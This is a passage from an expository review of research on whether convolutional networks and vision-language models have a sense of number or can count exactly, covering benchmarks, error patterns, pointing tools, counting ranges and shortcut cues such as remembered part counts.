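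Brandes, Groot and Alhama, in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (2025), considered another defence, that a network trained on photographs might fail on dots because they look unfamiliar. They trained networks on generated pictures of everyday objects, such as bottles and donuts, and tested the units on 16,000 such pictures. Only 0.39 percent of units were selective in a network trained only to name the objects, and 0.05 percent in one trained only on number. Both figures are below the 1 percent expected by chance under the first condition for selectivity alone, so the second condition must have excluded nearly all units.

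Yet the network trained on number could tell the 16 numbers apart fairly well. It scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 with familiar objects and generalized to new objects with a lower score. Brandes and colleagues infer that the joint activity of many units carries the information, and that none of these units has to respond to number alone. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger in which number became easier to read from an object-trained network after the selective units were left out. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* similarly finds that groups of units encode number in AlexNet after training on photographs. Counting selective units was therefore a poor test of number sense, because a network can tell numbers apart with hardly any of them and can have many without a sense of number.

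Brandes and colleagues' network, which was trained on objects, did poorly on number no matter how they read its activity. They suggest that Chapalain's network did better because it had to distinguish only six widely spaced numbers. These results are consistent with a rough sense of number in networks never trained on it, but not with a precise one.

Even a network trained on number may not ignore appearance. Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design on 9,600 dot pictures, and it named the right number for 95.6 percent of new pictures. When they let dot sizes vary by 50 percent more than in training, accuracy fell to 64.2 percent. It was still 95.3 percent for one dot but only 36.3 percent for thirty. A network with a concept of number should give the same answer when only appearance changes, and this one did so reliably only for the smallest sets.

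### Errors that follow Weber's law

The pattern of a network's errors is another kind of evidence, because the usual model of the approximate number sense predicts how often a solver will err. The model follows Weber's law, which says that the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the quantity. The Weber fraction, w, sets that proportion. With w = 0.15, the model predicts that someone comparing 8 dots with 16 will pick the larger set 99.9 percent of the time, but someone comparing 100 with 108 will do so only 64 percent of the time. Naming the exact number is harder, because the estimate has to fall within half an item of the truth. The model predicts that this will happen 60 percent of the time for 4 dots, 26 percent for 10 and 3 percent for 100.

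Nasr and colleagues' network showed the same pattern. It confused numbers more often when they were close together, and for a given difference it did worse with larger numbers. Units that preferred larger numbers also had broader tuning, but the width was nearly constant across units on a logarithmic scale, where 5 and 10 are as far apart as 10 and 20.

This makes the network's behaviour resemble that of people and animals, but it is weak evidence that the network responds specifically to number, because Weber's law also describes how people judge weight, length and brightness. A network that judged the amount of ink, with an error proportional to that amount, would make the same kind of mistakes on any set of pictures in which ink increases with number.

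### NumerosityVLM

Fu and colleagues' benchmark applies the controls and the test of Weber's law to vision-language models. It has 10,800 generated pictures of apples, butterflies or human figures on a white background of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each picture contains 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 items. There are six conditions, three of which keep the items' positions and sizes from the standard pictures. The benchmark includes 50 pictures for each combination of number, kind of object and condition.

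| Condition | What changes | Four stronger models (%) | Three weaker models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Items of 50 by 50 pixels at random positions | 77.80 | 20.19 |
| Total area fixed | Items shrink as their number grows | 79.09 | 32.20 |
| Outline roughly fixed | Items crowd together as their number grows | 77.72 | 20.87 |
| No texture | Single-colour silhouettes | 72.05 | 18.17 |
| No shape | Coloured dots | 77.71 | 17.18 |
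| No colour | Grey dots | 80.92 | 17.83 |

The seven models date from 2021 to 2025 and are small by the standards of late 2026, with language components of at most about 8 billion parameters. They chose from a list of answers, and guessing would score 8.34 percent. The weaker models were InternVL3-1B, which scored 15.56 percent, CLIP with 20.39 and LLaVA-1.5 with 27.24. The stronger models were LLaVA-OneVision with 71.28 percent, InternVL3-8B with 77.21, and two versions of Qwen3VL with 77.73 and 83.97. The weaker models tended to repeat a few answers whatever the picture showed, so they failed the most basic requirement of a number concept, that the answer changes when the number does.

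If the models judged by the amount of ink, they should have done worse with total area fixed. Both groups did better, and the weaker one gained 12 points. This counts against a simple reliance on ink, but it doesn't show that the models used number. In this condition, small sets have much larger items, which are easier to see. CLIP, for example, shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so an item 50 pixels wide ends up 11 pixels wide, while each item in a set of four is still 55 pixels wide. The models may also have learned from ordinary photographs that small items tend to come in large numbers. Testing large and small items for every number could separate these two explanations.

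Appearance had a modest effect on the stronger models. Their accuracy was almost nine points higher with grey dots than with silhouettes, although the number, positions and sizes of the items stayed the same. Fu and colleagues emphasize that the choice of model mattered far more than the condition. Partial omega squared, a measure of the share of variation each factor explains, was 0.325 for the model and 0.005 for the condition. The gap is partly due to which models were tested, since three of them scored little above guessing. The analysis also left out the number of items, which affected the stronger models much more than any condition did.

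Their accuracy was 94.94 percent for 1 to 4 items, 85.56 percent for 5 to 18 and 52.15 percent for 29 to 100. Although this decline resembles Weber's law, the law's prediction depends on the list of answers. From 7 items up, most neighbouring options differ by a factor of about 1.6, so a solver shown 46 items only has to rule out 29 and 74. The middle column below gives the expected accuracy of a solver that makes estimates following Weber's law with w = 0.15 and picks the closest of the twelve numbers.

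| Items | Predicted by Weber's law (%) | Four stronger models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 81 | 94.94 |
| 5 to 18 | 80 | 85.56 |
| 29 to 100 | 83 | 52.15 |

A larger w lowers the predicted accuracy but leaves it about equal across quantities. The models' actual accuracy drops steeply as the quantity grows, so their errors grow faster than the quantity does. Fu and colleagues also report that all models underestimate sets of more than 50 items, but only two numbers in the test are that large, and any wrong answer for 100 is an underestimate because 100 is the highest option. Choosing accurately from a widely spaced list doesn't require an exact count, so the test doesn't measure the ranges within which current models count exactly.

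Fu and colleagues looked for where the differences between models arise by training probes, small classifiers that predict the number from a layer's activity. The probes succeeded from the early layers of the part that processes the image, in strong and weak models alike. In the part that processes language, the number remained readable up to the output in the stronger models but became harder to read in the weaker ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that the weaker models mostly fail at turning visual information into an answer.

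The early success may have little to do with number. The probes were trained on coloured dots that all measure 50 by 50 pixels, so the dots' total area indicates how many there are. In models of this type, the first layer applies the same linear calculation to every patch of the picture, and the probes used the average over all patches. That average reflects the picture's overall colour, which changes as dots cover more of the white background. Training the probes on these dots and testing them on pictures with a fixed total area would show whether they detect anything besides area. Even if they did, this would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

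Comparing the two InternVL3 models better supports Fu and colleagues' conclusion. Both use the same type of image component, but the one with the much larger language component scored 77.21 percent, while the other scored 15.56 percent.

Fu and colleagues also examined how the models' language components represent number symbols. They entered "The number is n." for every n from 1 to 100 and found the main direction in which the internal activity varied. In the four stronger models, the numbers lay nearly in order along this direction, with larger numbers closer together, and a logarithmic curve accounted for 95 percent of the variation in their positions. The order was much weaker in the other three models. The models that did better on sets therefore also represented number symbols in a more orderly way, but with only seven models, this may reflect that they are better in general.

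### Number or magnitude in general

Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Some hold that people perceive number directly, as they perceive colour. Others hold that people sense a more general magnitude, made up of cues such as area and density, and infer number from it. These cues do influence people's judgements, and experiments with dots can't easily settle the dispute because researchers can never remove all the cues at once. In *Non-numerical features fail to predict numerical performance in real-world stimuli*, Sanford and Halberda (2024) instead used illustrations from children's counting books. They found that features such as area and outline did not predict how well people judged number in these pictures, which favours the view that people perceive number directly.

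For vision-language models, VisNumBench allows a rough comparison of quantity with angle, length, scale, depth, area and volume. Quantity is the easiest of these for the models, as Weng and colleagues report, but only on real-world images. On generated pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 70.90 percent of the questions about area, 55.10 percent of those about quantity and 31.18 percent of those about angle. Guessing yields about 24 percent, and people scored at least 90 percent on all three. Such uneven scores don't suggest a single sense of magnitude, although Weng and colleagues explain the trouble with angles more simply, saying that the training data probably contain far fewer examples of them.

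## The case that networks estimate instead of counting

Supporters of this view accept that networks have a rough sense of number but deny that they can reliably count. To tell 100 dots from 101, a network needs a procedure that processes each item once and keeps track of the total. Jia and colleagues take this view of vision-language models, as do Alberto Testolin, Marco Zorzi and their group at the University of Padova.

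The size of a network's errors is better evidence of whether it counts or estimates than its accuracy, because people who count also do worse on larger sets. Someone who skips one dot in a hundred gets the exact number 90 percent of the time with 10 dots, 61 percent with 50 and 22 percent with 150. With 100 dots, however, this person misses only one on average, while estimates with a Weber fraction of 0.15 have a standard deviation of 15.

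### Sets of up to ten

In *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025) showed seven vision-language models pictures of one to ten items and asked how many there were. The items were apples, people, butterflies, coloured dots or clip-art drawings, with 50 pictures for each number and kind. Qwen2.5-VL did best, with 89 percent for its larger version and 82 percent for its smaller one. GPT-4V scored 74 percent and Gemini Pro 60 percent, while LLaVA, BLIP-2 and ViLT scored below 40 percent.

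The Padova group also graded the models the way psychologists grade children. A "four-knower" answers "four" for at least 67 percent of the sets of four and for fewer than half of the other sets. No model got beyond this level. Testolin and colleagues suggest that current models "cannot count at all", since people recognize up to four items without counting.

That is too strong for Qwen. The larger version scored 89 percent overall, so even if it got every set of up to four right, it was also right on 82 percent of the sets of five to ten. Someone estimating with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would be exact on only about 36 percent of those. The grades are also unstable. *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, reports the same accuracy for GPT-4V but ranks it as a six-knower, a level at which children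 never stop.

As further evidence of estimation, the group compared the models' errors with those of an ideal observer who is perfect up to four and follows Weber's law beyond that. The correlations for Qwen, GPT-4V and Gemini were between 0.89 and 0.93. However, a model that made no mistakes would still correlate with this observer at about 0.8, because the observer's most common answer is always correct. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence of how the models reached their answers.

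Testolin and colleagues point out that all seven models answered in a single step. A person who has to answer at a glance can't count either, so the experiment measures how well the models judge the number of items at once. It doesn't show what they could do with more steps.

The group also asked image generators to draw a given number of items. The most accurate, FLUX, drew the right number 44 percent of the time. When asked for a number of dots, FLUX and DALL-E 2 sometimes arranged the wrong number of them in the shape of the digit, such as an 8, so the number word had led to the symbol instead of the quantity.

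### Looking at one item after another

In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025), Budny, Ghods and colleagues propose that such failures occur because models can't work through a difficult picture piece by piece, as people do, even though models such as GPT-4o can work step by step in text.

To test this, Budny and colleagues showed people and models 3,200 pictures of one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or overlapping, and either all the same colour or all different colours. The models did worse where people took longer, with a correlation of −0.97. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because it seems to be based on just eight averages, one per number, and any two measures that change steadily with number would correlate strongly.

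The effect of colour is better evidence. When overlapping shapes had different colours, the models did better, but people were not significantly faster or more accurate. Budny and colleagues explain that a model can refer to "the red shape" and "the blue shape" in its text and so go through the shapes one at a time. Their next experiment supports this. Models trained in step-by-step reasoning were right on 99.7 percent of the pictures of separate, differently coloured shapes, but did not improve significantly on overlapping shapes. OpenAI's o3, which could crop the image, was right on every picture with separate shapes but also did not improve on overlapping ones.

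So these models could count up to eight items when they had a way to single each one out. Their failures on overlapping shapes may come from not seeing where one shape ends and the next begins, which is a problem of perception rather than counting.

### Giving models a way to point

Children learning to count point at things, move them aside or go through them row by row. Jia and colleagues gave nine vision-language models similar aids. A model could request a numbered mark at any position in the picture, an enlarged view of one region, a grey patch over items it had already counted, or a grid. The tools don't recognize anything, so the model had to find the items itself. After each request for marks, it received the marked picture and a prompt to check for items it had missed or marked twice. It could use the tools up to six times before answering.

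The test used 682 pictures:

- 302 pictures of up to 200 dots, most of them black discs on white in regular, random or clustered arrangements.
- 200 photographs with 8 to 80 objects, from a collection named FSC-147.
- 180 photographs with 2 to 10 objects, from a collection named PixMo-Count.

Four of the nine models saw only about a third of the pictures.

For the dots and the FSC-147 photographs, Jia and colleagues knew the position of every item, so they could check each mark. A program pairs marks with items, at most one mark per item, in the way that makes the total distance smallest. It accepts a pair only if the distance is at most half the typical distance between neighbouring items, or 15 pixels if that is larger. This gives four categories:

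- On-target: a mark that the program has paired with an item.
- Duplicate: an extra mark close to an item that already has one.
- Phantom: a mark that is not close to any item.
- Omitted: an item without a mark.

One of the photographs shows 25 apples. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, placed 24 marks on it and answered 24. The audit goes as follows:

1. The program pairs all 24 marks with different apples, so 24 marks are on-target and there are no duplicates or phantoms.
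2. One apple has no mark, so there is one omission.
3. The answer, 24, equals the number of marks.

By Gelman and Gallistel's principles, the model violated one-to-one correspondence by skipping an apple but followed the cardinality principle. An exact-accuracy score would not distinguish this answer from a wild guess.

The audit can also find errors behind a right answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro first answered 32 for a photograph of 46 logs. With the tools, it placed 46 marks and correctly answered 46. Forty-four marks were on target, one was a duplicate, and one was a phantom. The two extra marks happened to offset the two logs it missed.

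### How far the models count

To find each model's limit without marks, Jia and colleagues asked for a "direct" answer, a single number with no visible reasoning. Accuracy goes up and down a little from one number of dots to the next, so they fitted a curve that may stay level or fall but never rise. The counting range (R80) is the largest number tested at which this curve is still at 80 percent or higher. These are the results from October 2026:

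| Model | Counting range on dots (95% interval) | Photographs with 2–10 objects (% exact) | Photographs with 8–80 objects (% exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 74.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 (6–7) | 62.2 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 (6–15) | 58.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 65.6 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 71.1 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 66.7 | 12.0 |
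| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 74.4 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 92.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 88.9 | 52.0 |

Grok 4.20's range is the shortest and the least certain. It was tested on only four pictures for each number of dots, so a single mistake lowered its accuracy for that number to 75 percent. On the 50 dot pictures given to all nine models, it was right 66 percent of the time, more often than five models with longer ranges.

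The two ranges of 150 are based on six pictures per number, but they are far too large for human-like estimation. To be exact 80 percent of the time with 150 dots, an estimator would need a Weber fraction of about 0.0026, nearly sixty times smaller than 0.15. The results contradict any general claim that networks can't be exact beyond small sets. They don't show that the two Gemini models count one item after another, since a network could also locate all the dots in parallel and add them up.

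Several of the models produce hidden text before giving a "direct" answer, so they aren't answering at a glance. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the median was 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), rising to 3,146 with 150 dots. That is about 21 tokens per dot, enough to write down where each one is. The Qwen models produced no hidden text. When Jia and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, the range fell from 7 to 2 for GPT-5 mini and from 7 to 4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They couldn't switch it off for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which still used about 500 tokens at the lowest setting and had a range of 120.

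Hidden reasoning may also explain why Grok 4.5 did worse than Grok 4.20 on the dots and on both sets of photographs. Grok 4.20 used a median of 1,894 hidden tokens, whereas Grok 4.5 used none for more than half of its answers.

When Gemini 3.7 Flash reasoned in visible text, its range dropped from 150 to 80 because it usually estimated instead of counting. In 6 of its 30 replies for 80 or more dots, it counted row by row, and all 6 answers were exact. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated each one and added the estimates. Only 8 of those answers were exact, and the 24 were about 7 too low on average. The model was therefore much more accurate when it counted than when it estimated, though the pictures it counted may have been easier.

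All nine models did worse on the photographs with 8 to 80 objects. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact count for 70 percent of those with 8 to 15 objects and 22.5 percent of those with 61 to 80. The number of objects can't be the whole reason, because the same model gave the exact count for 85 to 100 percent of the PixMo-Count photographs with 8, 9 or 10 objects. Real objects overlap, vary in size and run off the edge of the picture, and it isn't always clear which ones should be counted.

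### Why marking seldom helped

Marking rarely made the models reliably more accurate, as it should have if they only lacked a way to keep track. Jia and colleagues compared marking with direct answers for nine models on three sets of pictures. Of these 27 comparisons, two showed a reliable gain and four a reliable loss. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 14 percentage points on dots, where its counting range rose from 7 to 20, and Qwen3-VL-32B gained 13 points on photographs with few objects. All four losses were on dots.

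The main reason is that many models point badly. The table lists the models from most to least precise. The distance shown is the median distance from an on-target mark to its item, in thousandths of the picture's shorter side.

| Model | Distance from mark to item | Dots, direct (% exact) | Dots, with marks (% exact) | Answer equals number of marks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 100 | 94 | 89.9 |
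| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.1 | 36 | 50 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.7 | 48 | 36 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.7 | 96 | 96 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9 | 52 | 38 | 95.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.4 | 54 | 28 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.9 | 72 | 62 | 51.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 34.1 | 66 | 50 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | 48 | 18 | 64.7 |

On a dot picture 768 pixels wide, GPT-5 mini's pointing error comes to 31 pixels, but most of the discs have a radius of only 14, so even the marks counted as on target would typically miss the disc. It also left 79 of every 100 items unmarked. Precise pointing was not enough either, since the two strongest Gemini models had almost no room to improve on dots, and in crowded photographs even models that pointed well skipped many objects. In those photographs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects but placed only about 4 duplicate marks. Children similarly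 lose their place more often than they count something twice.

The models also rarely corrected their marks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite requested a second round of marks in only 17 percent of its attempts. When Jia and colleagues removed the prompt to check for mistakes, the model's accuracy on a harder selection of pictures rose from 39.9 to 45.5 percent. With the prompt, it more often gave an answer larger than its number of marks, and such answers were right only 17 percent of the time. For these answers, it had apparently made a new estimate instead of looking for the missing items.

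Seeing the marks made little difference to accuracy. When the models instead listed the position of every item in text and never saw marks on the picture, they were at least as accurate as with marking in 11 of 15 comparisons.

Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models*, had more success with a similar list. They showed models generated pictures of 8 to 40 solid shapes, such as cubes and spheres, and asked them to draw a box around each object, label it and then count the boxes. This method significantly improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not of GPT-5. With the best prompt for each model, Gemini gave the exact count for 80 percent of the pictures, Claude for 61 percent and GPT-5 for 21 percent.

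The objects may explain the difference between the two experiments. Averaged over all prompts, Gemini was exact on 70 percent of pictures with mixed shapes but only 53 percent of those with a single shape. As Budny and colleagues would predict, a "red cone" is easier to distinguish from its neighbours in text than one black dot among forty. On ordinary photographs, only Gemini improved, and only slightly. Hou and colleagues conclude that models mostly make approximate guesses. This fits GPT-5's results but not Gemini's score of 80 percent, since an estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would be exact on about 14 percent of such pictures.

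### Whether the answer comes from the marks

A model could estimate 20, place 20 marks and answer 20 without using the marks. Jia and colleagues tested this by secretly removing one on-target mark after the model's first round and renumbering the rest. A model that bases its answer on the marks should either replace the missing one or lower its answer by one.

Gemini 3.7 Flash marked the item again in all 68 trials with dots and in 70 percent of those with photographs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 81 percent of trials with dots and 34 percent of those with photographs. In most trials, both models gave the number of marks visible at the end. GPT-5 mini restored the mark in only a third of its trials and was more likely to give a number that didn't match the picture. Jia and colleagues conclude that for models that point precisely, "the trace is the computation".

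The evidence for this is mixed. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the right number for nearly all the dot pictures without marks. If it had worked out that there were 20 dots and then saw 19 marks, it would also have added one and answered 20. The photographs are a better test because there the model's number of marks matched its direct answer only about half the time. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, removing a mark lowered its answer on the dot pictures by an average of 1.75, but the interval runs from −4.72 to 0.87, so there may have been no effect.

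Another experiment is evidence against the conclusion. When Gemini 3.7 Flash could place only one mark at a time, it left 68 percent of the dots unmarked but still gave the exact number for 85 percent of the pictures. Those answers must have come from something other than the marks.

Qwen3-VL-8B, which points only moderately well, is the clearest case of reading the answer off the marks. It gave the visible number in every trial with dots, although it had restored the missing mark in fewer than half of them. It followed the cardinality principle almost perfectly but often relied on wrong marks.

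### Counting in another order

Jia and colleagues tested whether the order of counting affects the total by having four models mark the dots in 68 pictures, both in reading order and from the bottom right to the top left. They ran each order twice because hosted models can give different answers to the same request. Marking in reverse may also be harder, so they rotated the pictures by 180 degrees and had the models mark them in reading order, which reaches the dots in reverse. The table shows how often two runs gave the same total.

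| Model | Same order twice (%) | Opposite orders (%) | Original and rotated picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 86.8 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65.4 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.7 | 24.3 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.7 | 13.2 | 30.1 |

For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reversing the order lowered agreement by about 22 points, while rotating the picture lowered it by only about 10. Roughly half of that 22-point drop therefore came from the difficulty of marking backwards. The other half suggests that the order itself changed the total. The effect was much larger for Qwen3-VL-8B and absent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. However, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right more than 90 percent of the time here, so its totals had to mostly match however it arrived at them.

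A simpler test compares a model's answers for a picture and its mirror image. On 143 pictures of dots and objects, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's direct answers matched only 36 percent of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B's direct answers matched 68 percent of the time, but it was right on only about 30 percent of the pictures, so it often repeated the same wrong number. With marks, its agreement fell to 33 percent. Jia and colleagues did not repeat the unflipped pictures as a control, so an unknown part of the disagreement is ordinary variation between runs.

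Results for different arrangements of dots give some evidence that marking changed the model's method. Children count regular rows more accurately than scattered items. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered directly, it was exact on 51 percent of regular arrangements, 58 percent of random ones and 67 percent of clusters. With marks, the order reversed, with 90 percent exact on regular arrangements, 79 percent on random ones and 71 percent on clusters. A model could get regular arrangements right by multiplying rows by columns, so Jia and colleagues also tested square grids with empty places, where multiplying gives the wrong total. The model was still exact on 90 percent of these. When they tilted the grid so that the rows no longer ran from left to right, accuracy fell to 30 percent. An orderly path through the dots seems to have helped the model keep track of which ones it had counted.

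### Whether newer models are closing the gap

Newer models count much better on some tests. *SITUATE* (Peinl, Tischler and colleagues, 2026) tested models on counting 0 to 15 objects in computer-generated rooms. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the exact count on 36.3 percent of the questions, and the newer, larger Qwen3-VL-32B did so on 79.2 percent. The paper also tested Molmo, a 2024 model with special training in counting. Molmo scored 87.1 percent on PixMo-Count, the dataset it had trained on, but 47.4 percent on the generated rooms. Such training can therefore raise a score without producing a procedure that works on any set of objects.

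*WeVisOne-VL* (2026) describes a more direct way to train the procedure. The model draws boxes around objects one after another, and the evaluators take the number of boxes as its count. During part of the training, it earns a reward that depends on how well the boxes fit and falls with every object it misses or boxes twice. For 25 apples, 24 perfect boxes earn 48/49, and 25 perfect boxes plus a duplicate earn 50/51. In October 2026, the version with 4 billion parameters counted exactly on 89.6 percent of the PixMo-Count test, compared with 65.6 percent for the general model of the same size that it builds on. In scenes with mixed objects, it counted exactly on 40.4 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the general model. The model has learned to box each object once, at least some of the time, but the evaluators' program does the final count.

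Counting objects in video remains difficult even for strong models. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 2,600 short generated videos in which the camera turns past 5 to 50 motionless cubes or spheres. No model counted exactly in more than 27.6 percent of the videos, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a counting range of 150 on dots. Unlike dots on a page, the objects leave the frame, so a solver has to work out which ones it has already seen. The models also received only ten frames from each video.

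Each model in this test favoured certain numbers, and its accuracy was high for those but fell sharply for their neighbours. This pattern fits neither careful counting nor smooth estimation, but a model that estimates well and then rounds to one of a few numbers would produce it. A model's internal estimate can be better than its answer, as *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* reports for numbers beyond the training range.

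As of December 2026, no one appears to have published counting ranges for the newest models, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. The best two models that Jia and colleagues tested already gave the exact number for so many of the dot pictures that a stronger model could hardly do much better. Crowded photographs leave more room for improvement, since both models were exact on only about a fifth of those with 61 to 80 objects.

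## Right answers from the wrong cues

Besides the area of the dots and the most common answer, other cues can replace number. A network can recall how many parts a familiar thing usually has, pick out the right option by comparing it with the wrong ones, or misread digits in a way that leaves the sums correct. Researchers have a control for each of these shortcuts, but a network that passes these controls may still not have used number.

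### Recalling the usual number

A model that recognizes a chicken in a photograph can answer that the chicken has two legs without counting them, and the answer will nearly always be right. To test whether the model counts, researchers change the picture so that the usual number is wrong.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They gave 91 animals an extra leg and made similar small changes to logos, flags, chessboards and other game boards. The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly, but only 17.05 percent of the questions about the altered ones. In 75.70 percent of cases, they gave the answer that would have been right for the original.

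The 17.05 percent figure is an average over seven tasks, one of which asks yes-or-no questions about optical illusions. The models scored 50.87 percent on that task, about what guessing would yield. Without it, the average drops to 11.4 percent, and on animal legs the models averaged 2.12 percent. However, some of the tasks are hard even for a solver with no expectations about the answer. Go boards normally have 19 lines each way, so an altered one requires counting to 18 or 20. People working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 percent.

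Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) kept most of the numbers in *CounterCount* small to avoid this problem. They used an image generator to make an ordinary picture and then change the number of one part, so that a rabbit has four ears or a car has six wheels. The background, lighting and viewpoint stay the same. The 554 pairs of pictures cover 379 subjects, from spiders to the Starbucks logo. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose each answer from four options with their reasoning mode switched off.

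The models were right on 91.6 percent of the ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent of the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of the models on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9 percent, but it scored 47.5 percent on the altered ones, well below the 64.6 percent of Gemma-4-31B, an open model. A high score on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model bases its answer on what it is supposed to count.

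When the models answered wrongly on altered pictures, they chose the usual number 77 percent of the time. Random errors would have matched it about 33 percent of the time, because it was one of three wrong options. The models overlooked removed parts more often than added ones, giving the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with parts removed and 22 to 36 percent of those with parts added.

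The human scores are somewhat inflated. Each comes from a majority vote among 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. If each person were right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98 percent of the time. The participants had also passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew unusual numbers could occur.

In the main test, Alzahrani and colleagues did not warn the models that some images were digitally altered. Adding that warning, along with an instruction to count only what was visible, raised accuracy on altered pictures only a little, to 53.8 percent. The table compares this with three other changes.

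| Change | Accuracy on altered pictures (points) | Answers equal to the usual number (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that numbers may be unrealistic | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Thinking mode, in four models | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Stronger attention to the counted parts, in 14 models | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Blurring makes the subject harder to recognize but leaves the parts countable. It doesn't hide the subject completely, since a sharp feathered leg still suggests a bird. Thinking mode lets a model write out its reasoning before it answers, here with up to 16,384 tokens. Attention, in the last row, means the internal weights that set how much each part of the picture contributes to the answer. For that experiment, Alzahrani and colleagues tried twelve settings and kept the best one for each model, so 3.3 points is an optimistic estimate.

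All four changes have effects in the expected direction, but none comes close to closing the 42-point gap. Longer reasoning isn't a reliable remedy either. In Vo and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40 percent as the reasoning got longer, then declined. The model o3 produced no reasoning tokens for 36.1 percent of the questions.

### A failure of number or of attention

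A model that says a three-legged chicken has two legs may be unable to count them, or it may be able to but answer from memory. Alzahrani and colleagues favour the second explanation. In the two models whose attention they measured, the counted parts received 35.2 and 19.6 percent more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. This correlation doesn't show that attention caused the right answers, because large, clear parts could both attract more attention and be easier to count. Raising the attention directly is a better test, and doing so had a small effect.

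Other evidence suggests that the models get more information from the pictures than they use. A probe that Vo and colleagues trained on the activity of the models' image components reached 95.26 percent accuracy on leg counting. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that prompting Qwen2.5-VL or Kimi-VL to focus on a specific area of the picture can remove the bias. Claude Sonnet 5 can also count better than its score on altered pictures suggests. Its counting range was 20 when Jia and colleagues showed it dots, although it may have had more room to reason in their experiment.

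The expectation can also come from the image itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of circles or tally marks per cell rises from the edge to the centre, then broke the pattern in one cell. The grids were new, so the models could not have learned beforehand what that cell should contain. They still gave the number that fitted the surrounding pattern 43.45 percent of the time and the correct number 22.44 percent of the time.

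Lack of attention can't explain everything, though. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from the pictures, answers that followed the expected number fell by 40.58 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 21.09 points. Many of the answers that no longer matched the expected number were therefore still wrong. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures also fell from 69 percent with two parts to 20 percent with seven or more. Accuracy did not fall this way on ordinary pictures, where a model can recall even a large number. Recall seems to be the main cause of the errors, but on ordinary pictures it also hides a weakness in counting.

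Whatever the cause, these models often fail the second test of a number concept, which requires the answer to change when only the number changes. Passing is harder to interpret. Every altered animal in Vo and colleagues' benchmark has exactly one extra leg, so a model that noticed something odd could add one to the usual number without counting. CounterCount makes this shortcut harder to use because it adds and removes parts and changes the number by different amounts. But many of its pictures show only two or three of the part to be counted, which a model could recognize at a glance.

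### Comparing the answer options

Each puzzle in RAVEN, the benchmark on which CoPINet scored almost perfectly, is a grid of nine panels with one missing, which the solver chooses from eight options. Rules govern the number, position, type, size and colour of the shapes in each row. Under one rule, the numbers of shapes in the first two panels add up to the number in the third. A network that picks the right option in such a puzzle therefore appears to have added the two numbers.

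It could have picked the option without looking at the grid, because RAVEN's program made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is three small grey triangles. The eight options might then be:

- three small grey triangles
- four small grey triangles
- five small grey triangles
- three medium grey triangles
- three large grey triangles
- three small white triangles
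- three small black triangles
- three small grey squares

Six of the options have three shapes, six have small ones, six have grey ones and seven have triangles. A solver can therefore find the right answer, three small grey triangles, from the options alone by taking the most common value of each attribute.

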